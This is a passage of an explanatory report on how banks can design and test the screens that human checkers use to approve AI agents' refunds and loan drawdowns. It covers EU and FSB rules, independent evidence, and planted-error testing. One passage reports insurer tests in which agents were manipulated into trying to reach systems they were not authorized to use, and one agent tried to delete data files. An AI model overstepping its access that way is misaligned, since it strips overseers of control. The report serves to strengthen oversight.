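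The rule protects customers who pay through their bank and doesn't cover an employee approving an agent's refund. Banks can also get exemptions for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities find them secure enough. But a bank could use the same design for its own approvals, with the digest covering every field in the payload. A digest of only the amount and payee wouldn't be enough for a loan drawdown, because changing the loan number could charge the wrong borrower.

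Article 5 still applies, but the EU is replacing the law behind it. The Council of the EU's text of the new Payment Services Regulation (2026) keeps dynamic linking for remote payments and requires the European Banking Authority to draft new technical standards. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the text on December 1 and that the full Parliament is scheduled to hold a final vote on December 14. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

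The new regulation also deals with a problem that dynamic linking can't solve. A fraudster posing as the customer's bank can persuade the customer to approve a payment to the fraudster's account. The screen shows the correct amount and payee, and nobody changes them afterwards. Banks will have to refund consumers in many of these cases. A bank's checker could make the same mistake by approving a payment that exactly matches a misleading rationale.

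### How independent is the second view?

A second view is useful to the extent that it can be right when the first is wrong. A bank can test this by asking what single mistake or break-in would make both wrong in the same way.

| Source of the second view | Bank example | What could make it wrong in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Another tab that the agent fills in | A "ledger summary" for the £180 refund lists twelve charges | The agent's original mistake |
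| A ledger search that the agent writes | The search finds the twelve charges but excludes refunds | The agent's choice of search terms |
| A direct ledger read by bank software | A fixed search shows twelve charges and four refunds | A wrong ledger entry, or a break-in at the bank |
| A report from an outside party | Swift's record shows payments missing from the bank's database | An error or break-in at the outside party, or a falsified display |

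The agent's tab adds no independent evidence, though it may look like the best of these because it can be neat and easy to read. A search the agent writes is a little better because it returns real entries, which would expose a charge the agent had invented.

Suppose the agent leaves out something important in one proposal in 100, and a direct ledger read fails to show it in one case in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both will happen in one proposal in 10,000. But if the agent writes the search used for the ledger read, the results will probably leave out the same things, and both views could be wrong in nearly one proposal in 100.

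A checker who reads the ledger directly may still depend on the agent for the account number. If the agent has confused two customers, the checker will see accurate entries for the wrong one. The bank should take the number from the customer's login or the original case record instead.

For the shop owner's refund, reading the ledger directly is probably independent enough, because the likely danger is that the agent has made a mistake. It wouldn't have been enough at Bangladesh Bank, where thieves had access to the bank's own systems. For large payments that it couldn't recover, a bank needs a record from outside its own systems.

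Some outside checks happen before the money leaves. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number on a euro transfer. The Bank of Portugal's service checked 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief. This check could catch a payload with the wrong account number, but it can't show whether the bank owes the payee money.

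### Delay, work and wrong records

An outside check can delay a payment if the other party is slow to respond or its system is down. A bank might accept this delay for a large transfer but not for a £180 refund. Sometimes the delay is part of the protection. Under the new EU regulation, when a customer raises a payment limit by phone or through an app, the higher limit will take effect after four hours by default. This gives the customer time to realize that a fraudster is behind the request.

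Binding approvals to exact content also creates work, because every later correction needs a new approval. If staff corrected 50 of 1,000 approved proposals and each new approval took two minutes, the checkers would spend an extra 100 minutes. The bank could reduce this extra work by finishing its automatic checks before sending a proposal to the checker.

Someone also has to read the second view. Swift notes that many banks rigorously check their message confirmations and statements, but that others may not realize how important this is. If a bank buys an outside report and nobody reads it, the report may help investigators later but won't help anyone stop the payment.

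The second view can also be wrong when the agent is right. A ledger that updates overnight won't show a refund from this morning, and a payee's trading name may not match the name on its account. Suppose the agent and the second view are each wrong in 100 of 10,000 proposals, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 198 proposals, and the agent will be right in half of those cases. A checker who always trusts the second view would refuse 99 sound proposals. Frequent false alarms might also lead checkers to ignore real ones. When the two disagree, the bank should hold the payment while someone looks for a third record, such as the branch clerk's note of the June refunds.

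## What supervisors and AI law ask reviewers to be shown

Regulators have written much about the people who oversee AI systems, but very little about what those people should see on the screen. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its rules on human oversight don't apply until December 2027 and won't cover most payments and refunds even then. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published voluntary practices for banks in October 2026. Current US guidance on banks' models doesn't cover AI agents.

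### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The supplier of such a system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
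- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A reject button lets a checker override an agent, but the checker needs information to spot an anomaly such as the June refunds. The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier could argue that a short summary is enough for small decisions.

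Article 14 also has a rule similar to maker-checker, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, which is closer to the nurses' independent check than to a second signature. The rule has exceptions for police and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a bank that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't set a minimum time for a review. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but a bank might equally take it to mean a manual and a help desk.

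The bank must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but it doesn't have to show them to the reviewer. The Act's data requirements concern what goes into the AI system, so an agent could read a complete and accurate ledger without the reviewer seeing any of it.

### Being aware of automation bias

A supplier might try to meet the requirement on automation bias by putting a line on every screen such as "AI can make mistakes. Check the details." This is true of every proposal, so it doesn't help a checker spot the wrong ones. The warning that Citibank's checker clicked past in the Revlon case had the same weakness. A reminder may also fail to change what people do, since the students who installed risky phone apps knew the rule they were breaking.

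Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A bank controls much of the context, including how many proposals a checker gets in an hour and how managers react to refusals. Even if a supplier explains automation bias well, the checker could still have 400 refunds to approve by the end of the day.

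### Which bank decisions the Act covers

The main high-risk use in banking is evaluating the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (individuals, not companies). Glacis' *Annex III Classification* quotes the rule, which exempts systems that detect financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, the rule ordinarily doesn't cover systems for detecting money laundering either, unless the bank also intends to use them to assess credit.

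| Agent's task | Does the creditworthiness rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Assessing an individual's application for a loan | Yes |
| Drafting a credit memo about a company | No |
| Repairing the address on a payment | No |
| Refunding a fee | No |
| Preparing a drawdown under an existing loan | Probably not, unless the agent also reassesses an individual's credit |

Article 14 therefore doesn't cover the shop owner's refund, but it probably does cover an overdraft assessment by the same agent if she trades under her own name. A bank could have two approval screens for one customer, only one of which has to comply.

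The EU has also postponed these obligations through an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the affected uses, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027.

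### The FSB's voluntary practices

The FSB's guidance deals with agents and payments much more directly. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers a "menu" of 12 practices and states that they aren't an international standard. The tenth asks for human oversight that suits the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the work.

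For agents that carry out financial transactions, the draft recommended human approval or dual authorization above a certain value, limits on access to payment systems, and an audit trail of every transaction. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, it also recommended explanations that trace an agent's intermediate steps and reasoning, not only its final output.

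A bank could meet that recommendation with a list of the records the agent opened, taken from the software's log, or with a paragraph in which the agent explains how it reached £180. The paragraph would only be a longer version of the agent's rationale.

In its response to the consultation, Design Pty objected that the draft treats human approval as a control without addressing how a bank creates an approval, records evidence of it and verifies it later. This gap is serious because a bank that stores only the checker's name and the time can prove that somebody clicked approve, but not whether the screen showed the ledger or just the agent's paragraph. Saving the exact packet would prove what the screen showed, but not that the checker read it.

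The FSB published the final version of its practices on October 15. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that they remain voluntary. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that they don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change makes sense for checkers, who might otherwise read an agent's note as they would a colleague's.

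### US guidance on models

US regulators expect banks to test and monitor the models they use, under guidance on model risk. In 2026 they replaced the previous version, SR 11-7, after fifteen years. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB.

When an agent is involved in a wire transfer, examiners can still ask who prepares it and who approves it, because the guidance on separating those duties covers payments, not models. But the bank has to set its own standard for the agent. In *Agent Risk Management*, quintona expects examiners to ask what standard the bank set and how the bank tested it. An unsafe approval rate measured with planted errors would answer the second question well, but a certificate that checkers had completed their training would not.

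### Would a payload and a fluent rationale be enough?

Suppose a bank gives its checkers only the exact payment instruction and a well-written paragraph from the agent.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Would this packet satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but applies to high-risk systems only from December 2, 2027 | Probably not, since reviewers must be able to detect anomalies, but the article names no record they must see |
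| AI Act, Article 26 | The same | No answer, because the duty concerns the reviewer's competence, training, authority and support |
| FSB draft, June | Superseded, never binding | Not by itself, since the draft also recommended an audit trail, but it gave no clear answer on what the approver should see |
| FSB final practices, October | Voluntary | No answer from the approval triggers, which determine when a person decides and not what that person sees |
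| US model risk guidance | Guidance that excludes agents | No answer |

The EU's payment rule is stricter about the display, which must show the amount and payee. But a screen showing £180 and the shop's name would meet the rule even though the bank owes £120.

The packet best meets requirements that the reviewer have authority, and least meets requirements that the reviewer find something wrong. A bank's lawyers could reasonably conclude that showing the reviewer a payload and a rationale is acceptable for refunds, because no text in the table clearly forbids it. That would be a poor reason to choose this approach, because people often accept wrong answers that come with a fluent explanation.

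### The dispute over human approval

Some regulators doubt that human approval is the right safeguard. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that it matters more for firms to retain overall accountability (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

The FSB explained the reasoning most fully in its June draft. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make an error at any of them, so people can't follow every step as the number of agents grows. The FSB therefore favored "human-in-command" oversight for agents, in which people set the limits on what an agent may do instead of approving each decision. It also expected banks to need other AI systems to monitor agents and alert staff when one exceeds its limits. The bank and its staff would remain accountable.

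In one of the draft's case studies, analysts at a large bank approve fraud detection rules rather than individual transactions. The bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new rules, and analysts approve each one before the bank uses it. The system has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and to cut fraud losses by over 20% in half a year, compared with the same period a year earlier. Analysts couldn't review 80 million signals a day, but they can review each rule and test it on past transactions first. For refunds, staff could approve one rule that subtracts earlier refunds from the amount owed, which would correct the £180 and every similar case. A mistake in the rule would also affect every case, so the rule would deserve a much longer review than a single refund.

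The volume of work is a strong argument against having people approve every step, but a weaker one against having them approve the final payment. If an agent takes 200 steps on each of 500 refunds, that makes 100,000 steps, which no team could follow. Checking the 500 refunds at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, or six people working a seven-hour day, which is expensive but possible. If only 20 of the refunds exceed £1,000, one person could spend 15 minutes on each of those.

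The case for keeping approval rests mostly on the difficulty of undoing a wrong payment. Stephen T, who also responded to the consultation, quotes the FSB's warning that overriding or remedying an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". Accountability determines who answers for a loss and may make managers more careful, but it can't reverse an irrevocable wire. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) describes a further risk, that agents may act outside their limits before anyone notices. DIGIT, citing the final version, reports that in a life insurer's tests people could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems they weren't authorized to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

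The two sides disagree less than the headline suggests, because the draft that favored human-in-command oversight also recommended approval for large payments. The October version moved further towards approval by calling for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses.

A value threshold is a reasonable compromise but has gaps. With a threshold of £1,000, nobody would look at the £180 refund, so software would have to find the June entries. An agent could also submit ten payments of £900 without triggering a review. The Revlon case showed that a bank should apply its threshold to the total as well as to each payment.

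*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), published in American Banker in June 2026, reported that bank leaders were starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored workers miss the mistakes of a model that is usually right. Certavixx Technologies describes a similar decline, in which oversight still exists formally but has become routine approval. A bank with this problem may be worse off than one that knows nobody is checking, because it relies on the checker and may leave out other controls.

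Complacency is a good argument against sending people hundreds of nearly identical proposals. It is a weaker argument against having them approve a few large payments, where a checker has time and reason to open the records. But better models could make complacency worse by making errors even rarer.

Using another AI system as the reviewer avoids the problem of human boredom, but the two systems can still make the same mistakes. Certavixx Technologies supports AI monitoring only if the monitor is structurally independent, and warns about monitors that share models, data or other dependencies with the systems they evaluate.

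## A worked packet for one loan drawdown

The rules leave most of the approval screen's design to the bank. This example uses an invented loan to show what the screen could include.

A borrower has a £500,000 construction loan that covers the full price of a building contract, and has drawn £310,000 so far. In November the borrower asks the bank to release the amount on the latest certificate from the surveyor, who inspects the site for the bank and values the finished work.

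| Line on the certificate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of finished work | £392,000 |
| Less 10% holdback | −£39,200 |
| Less earlier payments | −£310,000 |
| Amount due now | £42,800 |

The holdback is money the bank keeps until the building is complete. The OCC's handbook on commercial real estate lending puts it at 10% to 20% of each payment on commercial projects, to cover cost overruns and unpaid bills. The OCC also expects each drawdown to match the improvements made by the date of the inspection or certificate, so the right amount here is £42,800. The agent swaps the 2 and the 8 and proposes £48,200.

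### The weak packet

Suppose the checker sees only the payload and the rationale.

| Part | What the checker sees |
|---|---|
| Payload | Release £48,200.00 from the construction loan to the borrower's project account |
| Rationale | "The borrower has requested its November drawdown. The surveyor's certificate supports the request for £48,200. The loan has £190,000 undrawn, so this release is within the limit." |

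Everything in the rationale is true except the £48,200. That figure matches the payload and is within the £190,000 still available, so a checker who compares the amounts will find no problem. The checker can't verify the figure because the certificate isn't on the screen.

After the correct payment, finishing the building would cost another £147,200, made up of £108,000 of work and the £39,200 holdback. If the bank released £48,200 instead, only £141,800 of the loan would be left. The bank could deduct the extra £5,400 from the next drawdown if someone noticed the error in time. But if the borrower had already spent the money elsewhere, the loan would run out before the building was finished.

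### The strong packet

A better packet for the same proposal would show these fields, in this order.

| Field | What the checker sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | £48,200.00 to the borrower's project account | The payload, displayed by bank software |
| Drawn balance | £310,000 before, £358,200 after | The loan ledger and the payload |
| Undrawn balance | £190,000 before, £141,800 after | The loan limit, the ledger and the payload |
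| Cost to finish the building | £147,200 | The building contract and the surveyor's valuation |
| Certificate | An image of the page, with "Amount due now: £42,800" highlighted | The surveyor, who sends it directly to the bank |
| Earlier drawdowns | Dates and amounts, totaling £310,000 | The ledger, which bank software searches using the loan number on the borrower's request |
| Subcontractors' confirmation that they have been paid | "Not received" | The bank's checklist for this loan |
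| Certified amount | An empty box | The checker, who types it in |
| Flag | "This payment is £5,400 more than the certificate" | A fixed rule in bank software |
| Rationale | The same paragraph as before | The agent |

The agent's error affects the first three fields, as it should, because bank software calculates the new balances from the payload. The certificate and the earlier drawdowns reach the screen without passing through the agent, so its error can't change them.

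A checker could find the error by comparing the first field with the certificate, but people can look at a discrepancy without recognizing it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted an error that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants produced evidence exposing the error in 35 of 71 such tasks, but in five of those 35 they didn't realize what it meant. The flag gives the difference in pounds so that the checker doesn't have to spot it.

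### Reading and highlighting the certificate

The flag works only if the bank's software has the right figure from the certificate. If the software relies on the agent's reading, it will compare £48,200 with £48,200 and raise no flag. The surveyor could type the amount into a form on the bank's website when uploading the certificate. Alternatively, separate software could read the image and check the amount against the other lines, which give £392,000 − £39,200 − £310,000 = £42,800.

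The software can also suggest a cause. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine:

Change = 9 × difference between the digits × place value of the right-hand digit

Here that is 9 × (8 − 2) × 100 = £5,400. About one in nine random differences is also a multiple of nine, so this is only a hint, but the checker can start by looking for two swapped digits.

Highlighting saves time, but it can make a wrong answer more convincing. *HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", tested this with 63 students who judged whether language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Some students saw answers in which the model had highlighted the facts it used. They took 47 seconds per answer on average, compared with 62 for students who saw no highlights, and accepted more of the right answers (84% compared with 79%). But they also accepted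 more of the wrong answers (45% compared with 28%).

*HoT* estimates that highlights would still improve overall accuracy on real datasets, where most answers are right. That gain would matter little to a bank whose checkers approved more wrong payments.

In that experiment, the model chose what to highlight. In the drawdown packet, bank software should highlight the line labelled "Amount due now", whatever amount the agent proposes. A checker may still skip the rest of the page, including the list of work the certificate covers, so the packet should show the whole page rather than a cropped image of one number.

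### Showing what is missing

The row for the subcontractors' confirmation comes from a checklist that the bank sets up when it makes the loan. If the packet listed only the documents the agent had attached, a packet with four documents would look as complete as one with five.

The OCC advises that drawdown requests include waivers showing that subcontractors and suppliers have been paid for the completed work. In some places, an unpaid subcontractor's claim on the property can take priority over the bank's. The missing confirmation could therefore cost the bank more than the £5,400 error.

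The screen should show "not received", "not required" and "the system holding this record is unavailable" as separate statuses. If the system is unavailable, the confirmation may still exist, so the checker should wait or call someone. If the certificate is missing, the software should disable the approve button, because the checker has nothing to compare the payment against. If a less important document is missing, the bank could let the checker approve after recording a reason.

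### Evidence first

Forensic scientists also have to decide what an examiner should see first, because an examiner who has already studied a suspect's handwriting may read the same features into a disputed letter. In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the letter before seeing the suspect's writing. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because an official review had found circular reasoning behind the laboratory's mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield.

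*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that ranks information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. In the drawdown, the certificate comes early because it is relevant and fairly objective. The rationale is also relevant, but it comes last because it is an argument for one answer.

Between the two, the checker types in the certified amount, and software compares it with the payload. Forming a view before seeing the agent's reasons should reduce overreliance, as it did in the experiment with photos of meals. Typing the amount also has advantages over checking it by eye. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, had 195 students enter data from 30 sheets each. Those who checked their entries by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who entered everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who entered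 it once. The students were copying data, not approving payments, but a checker who types £42,800 from the certificate is doing much the same as entering the data a second time.

Typing the amount may also keep the checker from approving out of habit. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people miss rare targets partly because they get used to responding "nothing there" and do it too quickly. Typing a different amount for each drawdown is harder to do by habit than clicking "approve".

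A checker in a hurry could copy £48,200 from the top of the screen into the box. To prevent this, a bank could hide the proposed amount and the new balances for large drawdowns until the checker has typed a figure. The screen would still show straight away that money was leaving the bank and where it was going, which Citibank's staff needed to know in the Revlon case. The flag should also appear only after the checker has typed the amount, because otherwise the checker could work out what to type from the flag without opening the certificate.

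### The case for an earlier rationale

A rationale can explain why a correct payment looks wrong. Suppose the borrower's request had included £5,400 for an architect's fee, which the loan agreement allowed. The correct payment would then be £48,200, but the certificate would still show £42,800. Without a rationale explaining the mismatch, a checker might spend ten minutes searching the file or refuse a correct payment.

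This is also why the bank shouldn't have software reject every payment that differs from the certificate. The bank could add fees to the comparison, but someone would still have to decide whether an unusual cost was allowed.

An early rationale could also show the checker where to look. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden error, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did at least one check beyond the required test. But in 23 tasks their checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own code. They were willing to check but hadn't worked out what might be wrong. A note such as "Item 7 on the certificate is a design change" would give a bank checker something specific to examine.

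One compromise is to split the rationale. The agent could list only the exceptions near the top, citing a record for each, such as "£5,400: architect's fee, invoice 118". Bank software would fetch the invoice and show it beside the certificate. The agent's argument for approving the payment would stay at the bottom.

This would also help the checker tell the two cases apart. If the £5,400 is a fee, there will be an invoice for it. If the agent has swapped two digits, it won't have detected the difference, so its list of exceptions will be empty and the flag will remain unexplained.

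### Errors the strong packet would miss

Now suppose the agent reads the certificate correctly and proposes £42,800, but the surveyor has certified work that nobody has done. The certificate is genuine and matches the payload. The checker types £42,800, no flag appears, and the bank pays.

The cost to finish the building wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the surveyor overstated the finished work by £30,000, the payment would be £27,000 too high after the 10% holdback, and the cost to finish would be £27,000 too low. The undrawn balance would still seem exactly enough, because the payment and the cost to finish depend on the same valuation.

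The OCC lists fraudulent diversion of drawdowns among the threats to construction projects, and expects banks to inspect sites and confirm progress independently. Here the surveyor already does this. To catch the surveyor's errors, the bank would need someone else to visit the site, perhaps for the largest drawdowns and a random sample of the rest. Until that happens, the £39,200 holdback gives the bank some protection.

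A certificate can also be accurate but cover the wrong work. In *Lloyds Bank Plc v McBains Cooper Consulting Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 2018), Lloyds had lent £2.625 million to turn a former bingo hall in London into a church. The bank hired McBains to inspect the site, check each drawdown request and confirm that the rest of the loan would cover the remaining costs.

In 2008 the builder began work on an extra third floor, which the loan didn't cover. The certificate for August included £10,000 for this work. McBains recommended payment, then recommended further payments of £30,596 in September and £158,000 in October. By the time the loan ran out in 2009, the bank had paid £259,792 for the third floor.

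The builder had done this work, so a packet that only compared the payment with the certificate would have shown no error. The checker would also have needed a list of the work the loan covered, next to the items on the certificate. McBains lacked this information too, because Lloyds never gave the firm the letter setting out the loan's terms and McBains never asked for it.

Another problem was that McBains used the same sentence in each of its first eight progress reports to confirm that enough money remained to finish the project. The bank's manager had known from the start that the loan was at least £200,000 short. The Court of Appeal found McBains negligent over the third-floor payments but held the bank two-thirds responsible, so McBains was liable for only £86,597.

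### Learning from airport screening

A bank can test how well a packet works by planting known errors among the real proposals. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to some of the images of passengers' bags. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of real threats in airport baggage checks well below 1%. The planted images let screeners see more threats and learn how well they are doing. At many airports, screeners who catch too few must take more training and pass a test before they can work again.

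Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88% of the planted threat images. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images for realism, 34% contained a visual flaw or an unlikely situation. For example, a gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. If screeners learn to spot such signs, the hit rate will overstate how many real threats they would catch.

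When the system added a threat to a bag or suitcase, 8% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 65% when it added one to loose items in a tray. A bank should therefore start with a real past drawdown instead of inventing a borrower with a thin file. It could change £42,800 to £48,200 in the payload and the rationale but not in the certificate, since a real mistake by the agent would leave the certificate unchanged.

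The bank also has to use the results. GAO, which audits US government programs, reported in 2016 that American airports had not sent all of their results from these tests to a national database, partly because of software problems. The missing data limited the government's ability to use the results to improve training.

### Choosing the errors

The unsafe approval rate a bank measures can depend heavily on which errors it plants. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 75% of the errors in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. With the same checkers and the same screen, a bank would measure an unsafe approval rate of 25% if it planted only errors like those in the easiest task, and 92% if it planted only errors like those in the hardest.

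The easiest task happened to resemble the £180 refund to the shop owner. The agent's program ignored refunds when it calculated what a customer owed. Participants could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

A bank could test its checkers by putting deliberate errors in drawdown packets: swapped digits, last month's certificate, a certificate it has already paid, work the loan doesn't cover, or a missing document. It should report how often checkers catch each kind of error, because an overall average would hide a kind that they nearly always miss.

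Asking checkers how sure they feel is a poor substitute for testing them with planted errors. When participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a hidden error, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

The planted errors might also make checkers more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that a bank should space out its planted errors, since one planted just after another could make checkers look more alert than they usually are.

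### Measuring both approval rates

Suppose checkers approve 12 of 60 planted errors. The unsafe approval rate is 20%, but 60 is a small sample. Wilson's method gives a range for the true rate:

(p + c²/2n ± c × √(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + c²/n)

With p at 0.20, n at 60, and c at 1.96 for a 95% interval, the result is about 12% to 32%. If a new packet cut the number of approved errors to 6 of 60, its interval would be about 5% to 20%, and the improvement could still be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 20% to 10%, the bank would need about 200 planted errors for each packet. It should also spread them across many checkers, because 60 decisions by two people mostly reflect how those two people work.

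The bank also needs to know how often checkers approve legitimate requests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including making them work in pairs and slowing them down. The only one that worked was giving people occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

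Signal detection theory, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies to airport screening, offers a way to separate suspicion from skill. Refusing a wrong proposal counts as a hit, and refusing a sound one counts as a false alarm. A standard measure of how well someone tells the two apart is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. The packets below are invented.

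| Packet | Planted errors refused | Sound proposals refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 2.12 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

Checkers with packet B catch more errors than those with packet A, but only because they refuse more proposals overall, including sound ones. Packet C helps checkers tell wrong proposals from sound ones. The formula assumes that the evidence for an error follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and wrong proposals. That may not be true in a bank, so the bank should also report the two approval rates.

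To measure the legitimate approval rate, the bank has to know which proposals are sound. Experienced staff could fully investigate a random sample of ordinary drawdowns, using records from outside the packet. The bank could then calculate what share of the sound ones the checkers approved.

### Swapping the rationale

Planted errors show how often checkers miss mistakes, but not whether the agent's rationale misled them. To test that, a bank can show different checkers the same evidence with different rationales.

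For the swapped digits, the weak rationale might be "Certificate supports £48,200. Please release." The strong one would contain the same false claim in fluent prose, along with the inspection date, the certificate number and the calculation of the new balances. These details should be true and already on the screen, so that the strong rationale is more persuasive without giving the checker any new facts.

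The bank would write two rationales for the correct £42,800 payment in the same way and assign all four packets to checkers at random. No checker should see the same drawdown twice. The results might look like this, again with invented figures and 100 decisions per packet.

| Payment | Approved with weak rationale | Approved with strong rationale |
|---|---|---|
| £42,800, which the certificate supports | 90% | 94% |
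| £48,200, which it doesn't | 15% | 35% |

In this example, the evidence affects approvals more than the rationale does. With the weak rationale, checkers approve the correct payment 75 percentage points more often than the wrong one. With the strong rationale, the gap shrinks to 59 points, because the strong rationale raises approvals of the correct payment by four points and of the wrong one by 20 (95% interval roughly 8 to 32). The bank would have good reason to shorten the rationale or move it further down.

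If checkers approved 35% of the wrong payments with each rationale, the quality of the prose would make no difference, but the packet would still be failing. Checkers might be overlooking the certificate or trusting any proposal from the agent. A third version with no rationale would help separate these explanations. If the rate stayed at 35%, removing the agent's prose wouldn't fix the problem, and the bank should look at how it displays the certificate and how much time checkers have to read it.
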